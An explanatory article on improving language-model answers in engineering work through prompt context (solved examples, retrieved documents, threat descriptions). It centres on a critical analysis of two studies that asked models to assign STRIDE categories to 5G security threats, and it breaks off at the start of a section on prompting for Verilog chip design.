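# Adapting language models to specialised engineering through the prompt: threat descriptions, solved examples and retrieved documents

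## How text in a prompt changes a language model's output

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. An engineer working on a 5G network, a telecom standard or a chip design can put instructions, a description of the system, a few solved cases and pages from the relevant documents in the prompt before the question. The model will often give a better answer than it gives to the question alone, without any retraining.

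A model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare technical term may take several. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. After training, the weights stay fixed. A model's stored knowledge (papers call it parametric knowledge) is what it can reproduce from its weights alone, and an answer that draws on nothing else is closed-book.

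The prompt has to fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. Anthropic lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000. Either window can hold well over a thousand pages of a technical standard.

The same two developers also publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. It is June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2 and April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. A standard revised in September 2026 is too recent to be in either model's training text, and a company's private chip design is missing whatever its date, because the developers never had it. A model can still write a confident paragraph about a clause it has never processed, because the patterns of English and of engineering prose occur millions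 of times in its training text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) lists this tendency to fluent error, called hallucination, alongside stale knowledge and thin domain expertise as the main weaknesses of large models. Retraining can address the last two, but it is expensive and would be needed again at every revision.

### What each kind of context can supply

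*A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses "context" for everything from a simple instruction to an external knowledge base. For engineering work it helps to separate four kinds of prompt context, because each supplies a different kind of missing information.

Instructions state the task and often the format of the answer. Descriptions give the details of the case, including what the system is, which parts communicate with each other, and what an attacker might do. Solved examples, which are questions with their answers, can show a format more exactly than instructions can. They may also convey a method, though the extent to which they do is disputed. Retrieved documents supply facts that are missing or outdated in the model's weights.

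A prompt from Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, has all of these except documents. Its instructions tell the model to act as a 5G security expert, name six categories of threat and ask for the applicable categories with no explanation. A description of one threat follows. A longer version adds four solved examples, each a threat with an X or an O beside the initial of every category. The six categories form STRIDE, a widely used scheme for sorting security threats:

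- Spoofing: a rogue network function passes itself off as the genuine one and serves phones.
- Tampering: someone alters a firmware image between the supplier and the device.
- Repudiation: a technician changes a setting on equipment that keeps no log, and can later deny it.
- Information disclosure: an outsider reads user traffic on a link inside the radio network.
- Denial of service: a flood of connection requests stops a base station from serving its users.
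- Elevation of privilege: a device joins a reserved part of the network without authorisation.

One threat can belong to several categories. An attacker who reads traffic on a link discloses information, and if the attacker then replays that traffic, spoofing and tampering apply too. The right answer is therefore a set of labels, and a score has to count both the wrong labels a model chose and the right ones it missed. Precision and recall do this:

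precision = right labels chosen ÷ all labels chosen

recall = right labels chosen ÷ all right labels

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In one run, Pourhanifeh and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, six threats to label, which required 36 yes-or-no decisions. There were 14 correct labels. The model chose 18 labels, of which 11 were correct, so its precision was 11/18 (61.1%), its recall was 11/14 (78.6%) and its F1 score was 68.75%. Accuracy would be misleading here because a program that never chose any label would get 22 of the 36 decisions right (61%), but its F1 score would be zero.

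### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning means that a model does a task better because of material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the first convincing demonstration. At the time, researchers usually adapted a model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled cases. Brown and colleagues kept the 175 billion weights of GPT-3 fixed and varied only the prompt. The zero-shot prompt contained an instruction and no solved examples, the one-shot prompt contained one example, and the few-shot prompt contained as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

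GPT-3's closed-book accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The examples were other trivia questions, which could hardly have supplied the missing facts, so they more likely showed the model what sort of answer was wanted. In another test, the prompt gave a made-up word with its definition and a sample sentence, then defined "to do a farduddle" as to jump up and down really fast. GPT-3 had to write a sentence using the new word. It wrote about a little sister who "started doing these crazy farduddles", and it can only have got the word's meaning from the prompt.

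Brown and colleagues were unsure whether few-shot prompting teaches a model a new task or only helps it identify one it had met many times in training, and they suspected that the answer varied from task to task. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated these two abilities, which they called task learning and task recognition. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets with three kinds of solved example. The first kind had correct labels. The second had random labels, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". A model can still recognise from such examples that the task is to judge sentiment, but it can't learn from them which label fits which review. The third kind had arbitrary labels such as 0 and 1, and the prompt did not mention the task, so the model had to learn what each label meant from the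 examples. The researchers reshuffled which label stood for which class in every prompt, because the models tended to associate even "0" with "negative".

With random labels, even the smallest models scored above chance, but accuracy stayed flat as models grew and as examples were added. GPT-3's 350-million-weight version beat guessing by about ten points with eight examples. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, while large ones improved steadily as examples were added. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate as they were with correct labels. The improvement was weaker on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that recognising a task and learning it from examples compete during training,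 and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

If adding solved examples raises a model's score, an engineer cannot conclude that the model learned a method from them. The examples may only have helped it recognise a familiar kind of task, in which case even mislabelled examples would have helped. Correct labels should matter most where local usage differs from common usage, as with a company's own severity scale.

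Later work has looked for the mechanisms inside the models, and most of it concerns attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Function-vector heads carry a compact description of the whole task to the point where the answer begins. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that Yin and Steinhardt compared the two types across twelve models in 2025 and found that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot performance, especially in larger models. According to *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), these heads attend more to examples that show the task unambiguously, which is a reason to prefer clear examples over borderline ones. There is probably no single mechanism, since *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning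 in transformers* (2026) describes four separate circuits in transformers, the network design behind current language models.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most complete account so far of how examples in a prompt change a model's output. Gao and Gao gave models with three to four billion weights up to a dozen short sentences, each followed by the label "foo" if it was pleasant or "bar" if it was a complaint, and then a new sentence to label. In the middle layers, about twenty attention heads write the class of each sentence (pleasant or unpleasant) into the position of the label that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare its class with the stored classes and copy out the matching label. If no label has appeared twice, this lookup does not run and neither label gains an advantage.

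Gao and Gao checked the account by editing prompts and internal signals. Replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, while keeping its label, cut the odds of the right answer by a factor of about 18 in one test, though the effect was much weaker in Llama-3.2-3B. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class changed the odds by less than a tenth. The examples therefore affected the answer mainly through their class. The study covered only two-way sentence labelling in small models, not instructions or long answers. Outside researchers cannot repeat it on the leading models of 2026 whose weights are closed.

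### Retrieving documents

A few examples cannot contain everything in a standard, and a large document collection will not fit even into a million tokens. Retrieval deals with this by searching the collection for each question and adding only the results to the prompt. The method, usually called RAG, takes its name from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020).

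The documents first have to be split into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. Passage length is a compromise, since a very short passage is ambiguous and a long one mixes several subjects. Wu and colleagues suggest about 128 tokens for question answering and 512 for summaries, but see no general rule. A program can also cut at sentence ends or follow the document's own structure, such as the clauses of an engineering standard, instead of counting words.

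Next comes an index, so that a program can compare a question with every passage quickly. A keyword index scores passages by the words they share with the question, and the standard formula is BM25:

score = sum over question words w of IDF(w) × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × (1 − b + b × length ÷ average length))

Here f is the number of times w occurs in the passage, and k and b are constants that the engineer sets. IDF(w) is large when few passages contain w, so matching a rare parameter name raises the score far more than matching "network". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and long passages do not score higher merely because they contain more words.

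The alternative is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program embeds every passage in advance and the question when it arrives. In the system of Lewis and colleagues, a passage's score is the inner product of its embedding and the question's, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. This can match "handset" with "user equipment", which BM25 would miss because the terms have no word in common.

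The program then ranks the passages and puts the top few (often five or ten) into the prompt with the question, and the model answers. Lewis and colleagues also trained the question encoder and the answering model together. The simpler form does not change any weights.

Their system answered 44.5% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, exactly right with an answering model of 400 million weights, while a closed-book model with 11 billion weights got 34.5%. On the development set of those questions, the system scored 44.0% when it retrieved with embeddings and 31.8% with BM25. BM25 was slightly better on a fact-checking test, 75.1% against 74.5%, perhaps because the test's claims are full of names. Engineering documents are also full of names and exact identifiers, so the advantage of embeddings on search queries may not carry over to them.

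A language model still uses its stored knowledge when it is given retrieved passages. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a Natural Questions item, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time.

### One question, three prompts

Retrieved documents are stored outside the model's weights, so anyone can update the system by replacing them. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. Their system named the right leader 70% of the time for 2016 when it used Wikipedia from 2016, and 68% of the time for 2018 when it used Wikipedia from 2018. With the wrong year's Wikipedia, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. A system given an outdated technical standard could make the same kind of error, though the model tested was a small one from 2020, trained to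 use retrieved text, and newer models may behave differently.

In an invented standard for radio gateways, clause 6.3 of Release 4 lets a session key stay in use for 24 hours. Release 5, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, cuts the limit to 8 hours. An engineer building to Release 5 asks how long a key may stay in use.

Without documents in the prompt, the model may give a limit of 24 hours, from the older release, or 12 hours, because similar standards often use that figure. Either answer will be equally fluent. The best answer it can give in this case is that it cannot determine the limit. With clause 6.3 of Release 5 in the prompt, it can copy the limit of 8 hours and give the clause number for the engineer to check.

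With clause 6.3 of Release 4 in the prompt, the model will probably answer 24 hours, also citing a clause number. The clause exists and the quotation is accurate, so comparing the answer with the passage shows no error. The release number would reveal the mistake, but a passage from the middle of the document may not include it. The engineer then ships gateways that keep their keys three times as long as the standard allows.

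## Describing a threat to a model: two experiments on 5G networks

When an engineer asks a model to classify a security threat, the description of the threat may be the only part of the prompt specific to that case. Two studies from Carleton University in Canada tested such prompts on 5G networks. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, gave five commercial models only the names of six threats. A year later, Pourhanifeh and colleagues, including AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, gave eight small open-weight models a written description of the same six threats. Both studies asked the models which STRIDE categories applied to each threat.

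The categories matter because each has its own countermeasures. According to Microsoft's blog post *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*, a team that has categorised a threat should know how to mitigate it. For example, encryption helps against information disclosure, and reliable logs help against repudiation. A model that misses a label can therefore leave a network without a defence, while a wrong label creates some unnecessary work, which AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy regard as the lesser error.

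### The six threats

The threats and their reference labels, the answers counted as correct, come from the same group's earlier survey of 5G interfaces (Mahyoub et al., 2024). An interface is a link between two parts of the network. N1 connects a phone to the access and mobility function (AMF), which registers phones and tracks them as they move. Xn connects two base stations, F1 runs inside the radio network, and N3 carries users' traffic from the base station towards the internet.

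| Threat name (2025 prompts) | In plain words | Reference labels | Consequence in the 2026 description |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMF impersonation on N1 interface | A rogue AMF serves users | Information disclosure | "disclosure of sensitive user information" |
| 5G-GUTI and IMEI correlation on N1 interface | Someone links a phone's temporary identity to its device number | Tampering, information disclosure | The phone's location "can be revealed" |
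| Bidding down on Xn-handover | A malicious base station makes the network accept weaker security | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | The phone is "vulnerable to attacks" |
| Eavesdropping on F1 interface | Someone reads traffic inside the radio network | Spoofing, tampering, information disclosure | Information disclosure, then spoofing and tampering |
| False S-NSSAI on N1 interface | A device gives a false identifier for a slice, a reserved part of the network | Elevation of privilege | "escalation of privileges" |
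| Man-in-the-middle attack on N3 interface | Someone sits between a base station and the function that forwards traffic | Spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure | None |

These reference labels make up the 14 correct ones among 36 yes-or-no decisions.

### Names alone

AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy tested Sonar, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all current in early 2025. Their system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the question, gave the model the role of 5G security expert and asked it to "list only the applicable category or categories". Pourhanifeh and colleagues later reused this prompt. The user's message gave only the threat's name, such as "AMF impersonation on N1 interface".

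They ran this prompt with and without four solved examples, and with and without web search. Mean accuracy over the five models rose gradually from 63% with neither aid to 71% with both, a gain of about three correct decisions out of 36. A program that never chose a label would get 61%, so without help the average model got less than one more decision right. Mean F1 started at 52% and rose by about 10%.

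The five models scored about the same overall but made different kinds of errors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2 had higher precision and lower recall, while Sonar and Gemini 2.5 Pro had higher recall and lower precision. None averaged more than 72% accuracy across the four conditions. The results with web search are hard to interpret because the models could have found the published survey that contains the reference labels.

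Many of the errors were omissions. For the eavesdropping threat, nearly every answer listed only information disclosure and missed the other two reference labels, spoofing and tampering. For the man-in-the-middle threat, the models usually found three of the four labels and missed repudiation. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy call the missed threats second-order, meaning harms that an attack makes possible later. Repudiation applies to the man-in-the-middle threat because a sender can deny having sent an altered message, and the network may have no evidence of who altered it. A model given only a threat's name must work out these later harms and decide how far to follow them. The prompt did not specify whether they counted.

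### The viewpoint behind a label

All five models labelled the impersonation threat as spoofing in all four conditions. Its only reference label is information disclosure, so AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy counted all twenty of those choices as wrong. They suggest that the models judged the threat from the perspective of the AMF, whose identity the attacker takes, while the reference labels are based on the perspective of the user, whose data leaks.

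The models' choice is easy to defend. Shostack (2007), in *STRIDE chart*, a table Microsoft used to teach its developers, defines spoofing as "Impersonating something or someone else", and the threat has "impersonation" in its name. *strideSEA* (2025), a proposal for evaluating security with STRIDE, describes the scheme as taking the attacker's perspective, and an attacker who runs a rogue AMF is impersonating the real one. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats* describes spoofing more narrowly, as "illegally accessing and then using another user's authentication information". The reference label makes more sense under that definition, because a rogue AMF need not involve a stolen password.

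The choice of definition affects the scores. Adding spoofing to the reference labels for this one threat would raise every model's accuracy by one decision in 36, or 2.8 points, in every condition. That is about a third of the combined improvement from solved examples and web search.

Similarly, almost all the answers for the false slice identifier included spoofing, presumably because a false identifier resembles a false identity. The reference label is elevation of privilege, since the device gains access to a slice it has no right to use. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to choose that label in all four conditions. The reference label has firmer support here, because 3GPP's *Security Assurance Specification (SCAS) threats and critical assets* (2022), a catalogue from the body that writes the 5G standards, lists elevation of privilege as the only category for networks that fail to check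 slice identifiers.

An engineer could remove much of this ambiguity by stating in the prompt whose loss to consider (the user's, the operator's or the impersonated function's) and whether to include later consequences. Neither study tested such a prompt.

### Descriptions that contain the answer

Pourhanifeh and colleagues kept the same system prompt and replaced each threat's name with a short description. Some descriptions reveal much more of the answer than others. The one for eavesdropping contains the phrase "may result in information disclosure" and adds that this "can further result in spoofing and tampering" if an attacker replays the traffic. Those are the three reference labels in STRIDE's own terms, so a model can get full marks on this threat by matching words, without the second-order reasoning that most of the 2025 models failed at.

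By contrast, the description of the man-in-the-middle threat gives only the two ends of the link and adds that the attack can occur "if proper security measures are not implemented". The reference has four labels for this threat, and the description supports none of them in particular, so a model has to know from training what such an attacker can do.

Across the six threats, the descriptions give five of the 14 reference labels in the same or nearly the same words (for example, "escalation of privileges" for elevation of privilege). They paraphrase a sixth label, information disclosure, by saying that a location "can be revealed". The model must infer the other eight. The test therefore mixes two tasks, finding a category name in a text and working out the consequences of an attack, and a single score cannot show how well a model did at either.

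In ordinary work, the engineer would have to fill the same gap. If the engineer writes the consequences into the description, most of the classification is already done and the model adds little. Otherwise, the model has to work out the consequences itself, and its labels may rest on assumptions about the system that the engineer never sees. Human analysts also leave such gaps. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study with the automotive sector, a team using STRIDE recorded 27 threats, and the researchers found that 15 had too little information to judge. For one threat, the team wrote that a phone could be hacked but did not explain how.

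### Counting answers that are not answers

Pourhanifeh and colleagues tested four general Llama models from Meta, with 1, 3, 8 and 8 billion weights, and four domain-trained models built on the same family. Each prompt had either no solved examples or the four examples from 2025, and was either plain text or in the model's chat template. A chat template is the fixed layout, with markers between instructions and questions, used for conversations in the model's training. The three telecom-trained models have no template, so they got only plain text.

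The researchers also varied how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to adjusted probabilities. The researchers ran each sampled prompt ten times and kept any label that appeared in at least five runs, or the most frequent label if none did. Together the variations make 52 configurations, 26 for each decoding method.

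Small models often gave output that could not be scored. Some produced program code, some returned nothing, and some gave two conflicting sets of labels or an explanation that contradicted the label. One classified the two phone identifiers themselves, calling one a threat and the other a vulnerability. Pourhanifeh and colleagues counted such cases in an invalid output rate and lowered the score accordingly:

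invalid output rate = invalid outputs ÷ all outputs

penalised F1 = F1 × (1 − invalid output rate)

F1 can be computed from counts as 2 × right ÷ (2 × right + wrong + missed). The best configuration was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with solved examples, plain text and greedy decoding. This is the run used in the earlier worked example, with an F1 of 68.75%. All its outputs were valid, so its penalised score is the same.

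Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security-trained model from Cisco, returned one invalid answer out of six when given the same prompt. On the other five threats it gave 10 correct labels and 13 wrong ones and missed 1, for an F1 of 20 ÷ 34, or 58.82%. The penalty for its 16.67% invalid output rate reduces that to 49.02%. This is harsher than treating the invalid answer as blank, which would have added three missed labels and given 54.05%. Some penalty is still needed, because without one a telecom-trained model with one billion weights would rank first among the greedy configurations. Its raw F1 is 75%, but it gave unusable answers to four of the six threats, which reduces its penalised score to 25%.

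Chat templates mainly reduced invalid answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with greedy decoding and no solved examples, gave no invalid answers with its template. Removing the template made three of its six answers invalid and lowered its penalised F1 from 45.45% to 20.00%. Templates did not reliably improve the labels, and the study's best score came from a plain-text prompt.

One model listed three categories for the phone-identity threat and justified them with a European standard, ETSI EN 301 531, that the researchers could not find. They still counted the answer as valid and scored it as usual because its labels were readable. Penalised F1 therefore does not measure whether an engineer could trust a model's explanation.

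Pourhanifeh and colleagues' closing advice on prompts includes giving the model an expert role, restricting it to the six categories and supplying an answer template. Every prompt in both studies had the line about a 5G security expert, so neither measured that line's effect.

### What the solved examples added

The four solved examples give only a threat's name and its row of Xs and Os. Under greedy decoding, they changed the average penalised F1 of each model group, counting general and domain-trained versions together, as follows:

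| Model group | Change with solved examples (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +16.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +15.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +8.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.15 |

Pourhanifeh and colleagues suggest that models with one billion weights may lack the capacity to use examples on a task with several labels. Their sampled runs are consistent with this. Averaging the published scores in the same way gives gains of roughly 6 to 11 points for the three larger groups and a loss of about 14 for the smallest. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with its chat template and the examples, scored 9.00% under sampling, and 70% of its output was invalid.

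The gains had different causes. With its chat template, Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose 12 labels without the examples and 23 with them. Its right labels rose from 6 to 12 and its wrong ones from 6 to 11, so precision barely changed (50.00% to 52.17%) and nearly all the improvement came from choosing more labels. The X and O format may be responsible, since it requires a decision on every category, whereas a plain list can stop after one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted in plain text, improved mainly by choosing fewer wrong labels, which fell from 17 to 7, while its right ones rose from 10 to 11.

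The choice of examples probably matters too. All four are labelled with information disclosure, which also applies to five of the six test threats. Three are labelled with denial of service, which applies to only one test threat, so a model that copied the pattern would do better on disclosure and worse on denial of service. None of the examples shows repudiation, because Mahyoub and colleagues list only one such threat and the researchers needed it for the test.

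One of the solved examples, "A bidding down of Security features on N1 interface", closely resembles a test threat, "Bidding down on Xn-handover". Both are labelled as tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. In the 2025 study, all five models got every decision on the test threat right when they had the examples and no web search. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy point out the resemblance themselves. A model could score 100% on this threat by copying the row of Xs and Os from the example with the most similar name, without knowing anything about handovers. If a model had previously got two decisions on this threat wrong, copying would correct both and add 5.6 points to its overall accuracy. The mean rise in the whole study, with web search included, was eight points. The 2026 prompts contain the same example and the same test threat, so an unknown part of the gains in the table comes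 from this resemblance.

AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy conclude that examples improve performance. That holds for these six threats, but neither study replaced the near-duplicate or tried mislabelled examples, as Pan and colleagues did to separate recognising a task from learning it. Research on choosing examples for technical tasks has examined more closely what a model learns from them.

### Models trained on telecom and security texts

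The main purpose of the 2026 study was to find out whether domain training helps. The telecom-trained models, called Tele-it, come from a general Llama model that received further training on telecom standards, research papers, Wikipedia articles and web pages. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct received security texts instead, on top of Llama-3.1-8B. A fair comparison sets each against the general model of the same size with the same prompt and decoding. For Foundation-Sec, the penalised F1 scores are these:

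| Prompt | General, greedy | Security-trained, greedy | General, sampled | Security-trained, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, chat template | 53.85% | 50.00% | 46.15% | 50.00% |
| No examples, plain text | 48.78% | 48.00% | 43.43% | 48.00% |
| Examples, chat template | 55.56% | 62.86% | 61.11% | 64.71% |
| Examples, plain text | 68.75% | 49.02% | 64.71% | 37.84% |

Each model scores higher in four of the eight comparisons. The largest gap, under sampling with examples and plain text, comes mostly from invalid outputs and has little to do with knowledge of security. Before the penalty, the two models' F1 scores were almost identical (64.71% for the general model and 64.86% for the security-trained one), but 41.67% of the security-trained model's outputs were invalid. Further training on security texts may have made that model less likely to follow the requested format when the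 chat template was missing.

With plain text, the Tele-it models mostly did worse than the general model of the same size. They did better in 3 of 12 comparisons, all at three billion weights, and worse in every comparison at eight billion.

Pourhanifeh and colleagues offer two explanations. General models may already have learned from a good deal of telecom and security text in their original training, so more of it adds little. STRIDE labelling also requires a model to reason from an event to its consequences, match these to six abstract categories and follow a format, and neither family of domain-trained models was trained specifically for that task. Both explanations are plausible but untested. Lin and colleagues had reported in 2025 that specialised models were not consistently better than general ones on software vulnerabilities either.

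### How low the bar is

An F1 of 68.75% is 12.75 points higher than a program would score by ticking all 36 boxes. According to the reference labels, that program would have 14 right, 22 wrong and none missed, for an F1 of 28 ÷ 50, or 56%. Of the 52 configurations, 44 had a penalised F1 below 56%, including 23 of the 26 greedy ones. The average F1 of the five commercial models in 2025, without examples or search, was also below 56%.

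At least one model came close to following the rule. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, prompted with its chat template but without examples, ticked 29 of the 30 boxes on the five threats for which it gave valid answers. Its penalised score of 51.59% was the second highest among the greedy configurations without examples.

Two other rules do even better. One is to tick only the six labels that the 2026 descriptions state or paraphrase, and the other is to answer "tampering and information disclosure" for every threat.

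| Answer | Right | Wrong | Missed | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0% | 61.1% |
| Every label | 14 | 22 | 0 | 56.0% | 38.9% |
| Only labels the descriptions give | 6 | 0 | 8 | 60.0% | 77.8% |
| Tampering and disclosure, every time | 9 | 3 | 5 | 69.2% | 77.8% |
| Best model configuration | 11 | 7 | 3 | 68.75% | 72.2% |

The fixed pair of labels beats all 52 configurations. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because picking the pair requires knowing the reference labels, and the best pair might be different on another set of threats. But it shows how uneven this test set is. Information disclosure and tampering account for nine of the 14 correct labels, so any prompt change that makes a model choose those two more often will raise its score, even if the model is no better at analysing threats.

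With only 36 decisions, small differences in F1 also mean little. If the best configuration had missed one more correct label, its F1 would have been 64.5%, below the runner-up's 64.86%. With sampling, the best configuration's model and prompt gave two more wrong labels and scored 64.71%.

### Reference labels that experts could dispute

AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy acknowledge that their reference labels may not be the only correct ones. Microsoft's blog post calls STRIDE "not a rigorous classification mechanism" because, for example, a successful elevation of privilege can lead to tampering. Both studies cite 3GPP's threat catalogue among their sources for the threats, and the catalogue assigns some of those threats to more than one STRIDE category.

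The catalogue's 2022 version (Release 17) has two entries for eavesdropping. The one under spoofing lists spoofing, tampering and repudiation, and the one under information disclosure lists only information disclosure. The reference labels (spoofing, tampering and information disclosure) match neither entry. The 2025 models mostly answered only information disclosure, which matches the second entry exactly, but they were still marked wrong on two decisions each.

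Bidding down during a handover also has two entries. The entry for base stations lists tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, as the reference labels do, but the entry for the AMF lists only the first two. Pourhanifeh and colleagues gave their models a description of an AMF that fails to verify a phone's security capabilities, which is the situation in the AMF entry. A model that answered according to that entry would have been scored as missing denial of service. Both studies cite a later version of the catalogue, from Release 19, in which the entries may differ.

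Tampering is a doubtful label for the phone-identity threat as well. The nearest 3GPP entry, on networks that fail to renew a phone's temporary identity, lists only information disclosure. The reference adds tampering as a possible consequence. For the impersonation threat, however, the reference lists only the final consequence and omits the spoofing that leads to it. A model would have to guess which convention applied to which threat.

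3GPP itself describes human error in running a network as "hard to categorize within the STRIDE approach" and files it under denial of service, as one important category among others. A better test would have several experts label each threat independently and report how often they agreed, since their agreement would limit the score a model could reasonably reach.

### Name or description, and the missing "cannot tell"

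Comparing the two studies does not show that written descriptions improve accuracy, because the models, the decoding and the access to the web differed along with the wording. Small open models that had descriptions reached 72.2% accuracy at best, and much larger commercial models that had names instead of descriptions averaged 71% with examples and web search. Neither team ran a clean test, which would give one model the name, then the full description, then the description without its consequences, and compare the three scores.

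The models in the 5G studies are also old or small, and there appears to be no published STRIDE test of the leading models of 2026. The closest study, *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), covers AI in cyber threat intelligence. It tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM 5.2 on a related task, matching evidence from malware reports to known attack techniques. Its design avoids several weaknesses of the 5G studies. The researchers tuned their prompts on four reports and one attack campaign, then scored the final prompts once on 45 other reports and four other campaigns. They ran every input three times, kept only findings that appeared in at least two runs, and compared the models with simple rule-based programs. A STRIDE test with the same precautions would have revealed the near-duplicate example and how well the trivial rules perform.

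None of the eight models in the 2026 study ever answered that it could not tell which categories applied. Pourhanifeh and colleagues treat this as a failing of the models, in line with earlier findings that language models are poor at recognising the limits of their knowledge. But the prompt is partly responsible, because it asked only for the applicable categories, offered no option such as "not enough information", and described the man-in-the-middle threat in a way that might well have led a careful analyst to decline to choose. Pourhanifeh and colleagues also counted the output "none" as invalid, so a model that declined to label a threat would have lost as many points as one that printed program code.

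## Choosing solved examples for the prompt

An engineer who adds solved examples to a prompt has to decide how many to include, whether to use the same ones for every question, how closely they should resemble the question, what order to put them in, and whether to show the reasoning behind each answer. The 5G studies used only one combination (four fixed examples, answers only), so we cannot tell from their gains whether other examples would have worked better. Researchers have tested each choice separately, though mostly outside engineering and on models from 2020 to 2024.

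### Number, similarity, order and reasoning

More examples usually help large models, as they did for GPT-3 on trivia questions, and long context windows now allow far more of them. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds and sometimes thousands of examples, and it did much better on many kinds of task than with a handful. Few engineering teams have that many solved cases, and the extra tokens raise the cost of every question.

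A program can also pick different examples for each question from a pool of solved cases. Liu, Shen and colleagues did this in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021), using embeddings to find the cases closest in meaning to the question. GPT-3 did better on several tasks with these examples than with randomly chosen ones.

*Evo-Harness* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 short written lessons from its earlier failures instead of solved examples, and compared lessons specific to a type of task with general ones. On CL-bench, which tests working from unfamiliar documents, specific lessons raised the score from 29.5% to 33.7%, while general lessons raised it only to 30.3%. On SWE-bench Lite, where a model repairs faults in real software, general lessons did better (66.7%, against 64.3% for specific lessons and 63.7% for none). Closely matched material may matter more when the tasks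 differ a lot from one another, as they do in CL-bench.

The lessons also depended on an outside check of the earlier answers. When Opus 4.6 judged its own work, the resulting lessons lowered the two scores by 1.6 and 2.0 points. The same caution probably applies to solved examples with unverified model-written answers.

The order of the examples can matter as much as their content. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues changed only the order in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021). On some tasks the best order came close to the best results of the time, and the worst was no better than guessing. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) that GPT-3 favoured labels that were common among the examples or came near the end of the prompt. The 5G prompts, whose four examples shared a label, may have triggered the same bias. Newer models may be less sensitive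 to order, but an engineer can check by running the same examples in several orders.

The best-known evidence for including reasoning in solved examples comes from school mathematics. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote out the intermediate steps in eight solved problems, and the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of word problems rose from 18% to 57%. Developers now train most leading models to reason before they answer, so worked steps probably add less than they did in 2022. They may still help when they follow a company's own procedure, which a model could not guess.

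### The same three examples for eighteen models

The most thorough engineering test of solved examples comes from chip design. In *VeriInteresting*, Collini, Hennessee and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to write Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, from written specifications. Seven of the models were commercial, seven were open models for general use or programming, and four were specially trained on Verilog.

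They used two benchmarks. VerilogEval v2 has 156 tasks and scores answers by simulation, which runs the generated circuit on a fixed set of inputs and compares its outputs with those of a correct circuit. VeriThoughts uses formal equivalence checking, which proves that the circuit behaves like the reference for every possible input. This catches errors that simulation can miss because they appear only in rare cases, but it needs a trusted reference design.

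Each model received five prompt designs:

- Baseline: the benchmark's own prompt.
- Structured: a prompt with fixed fields for the specification and the code.
- Structured with reasoning: the same, with a field for reasoning before the code.
- Refinement: the model first rewrites the specification to make it clearer, then writes code from its own rewrite.
- Refinement with reasoning: the same, with explicit reasoning added.

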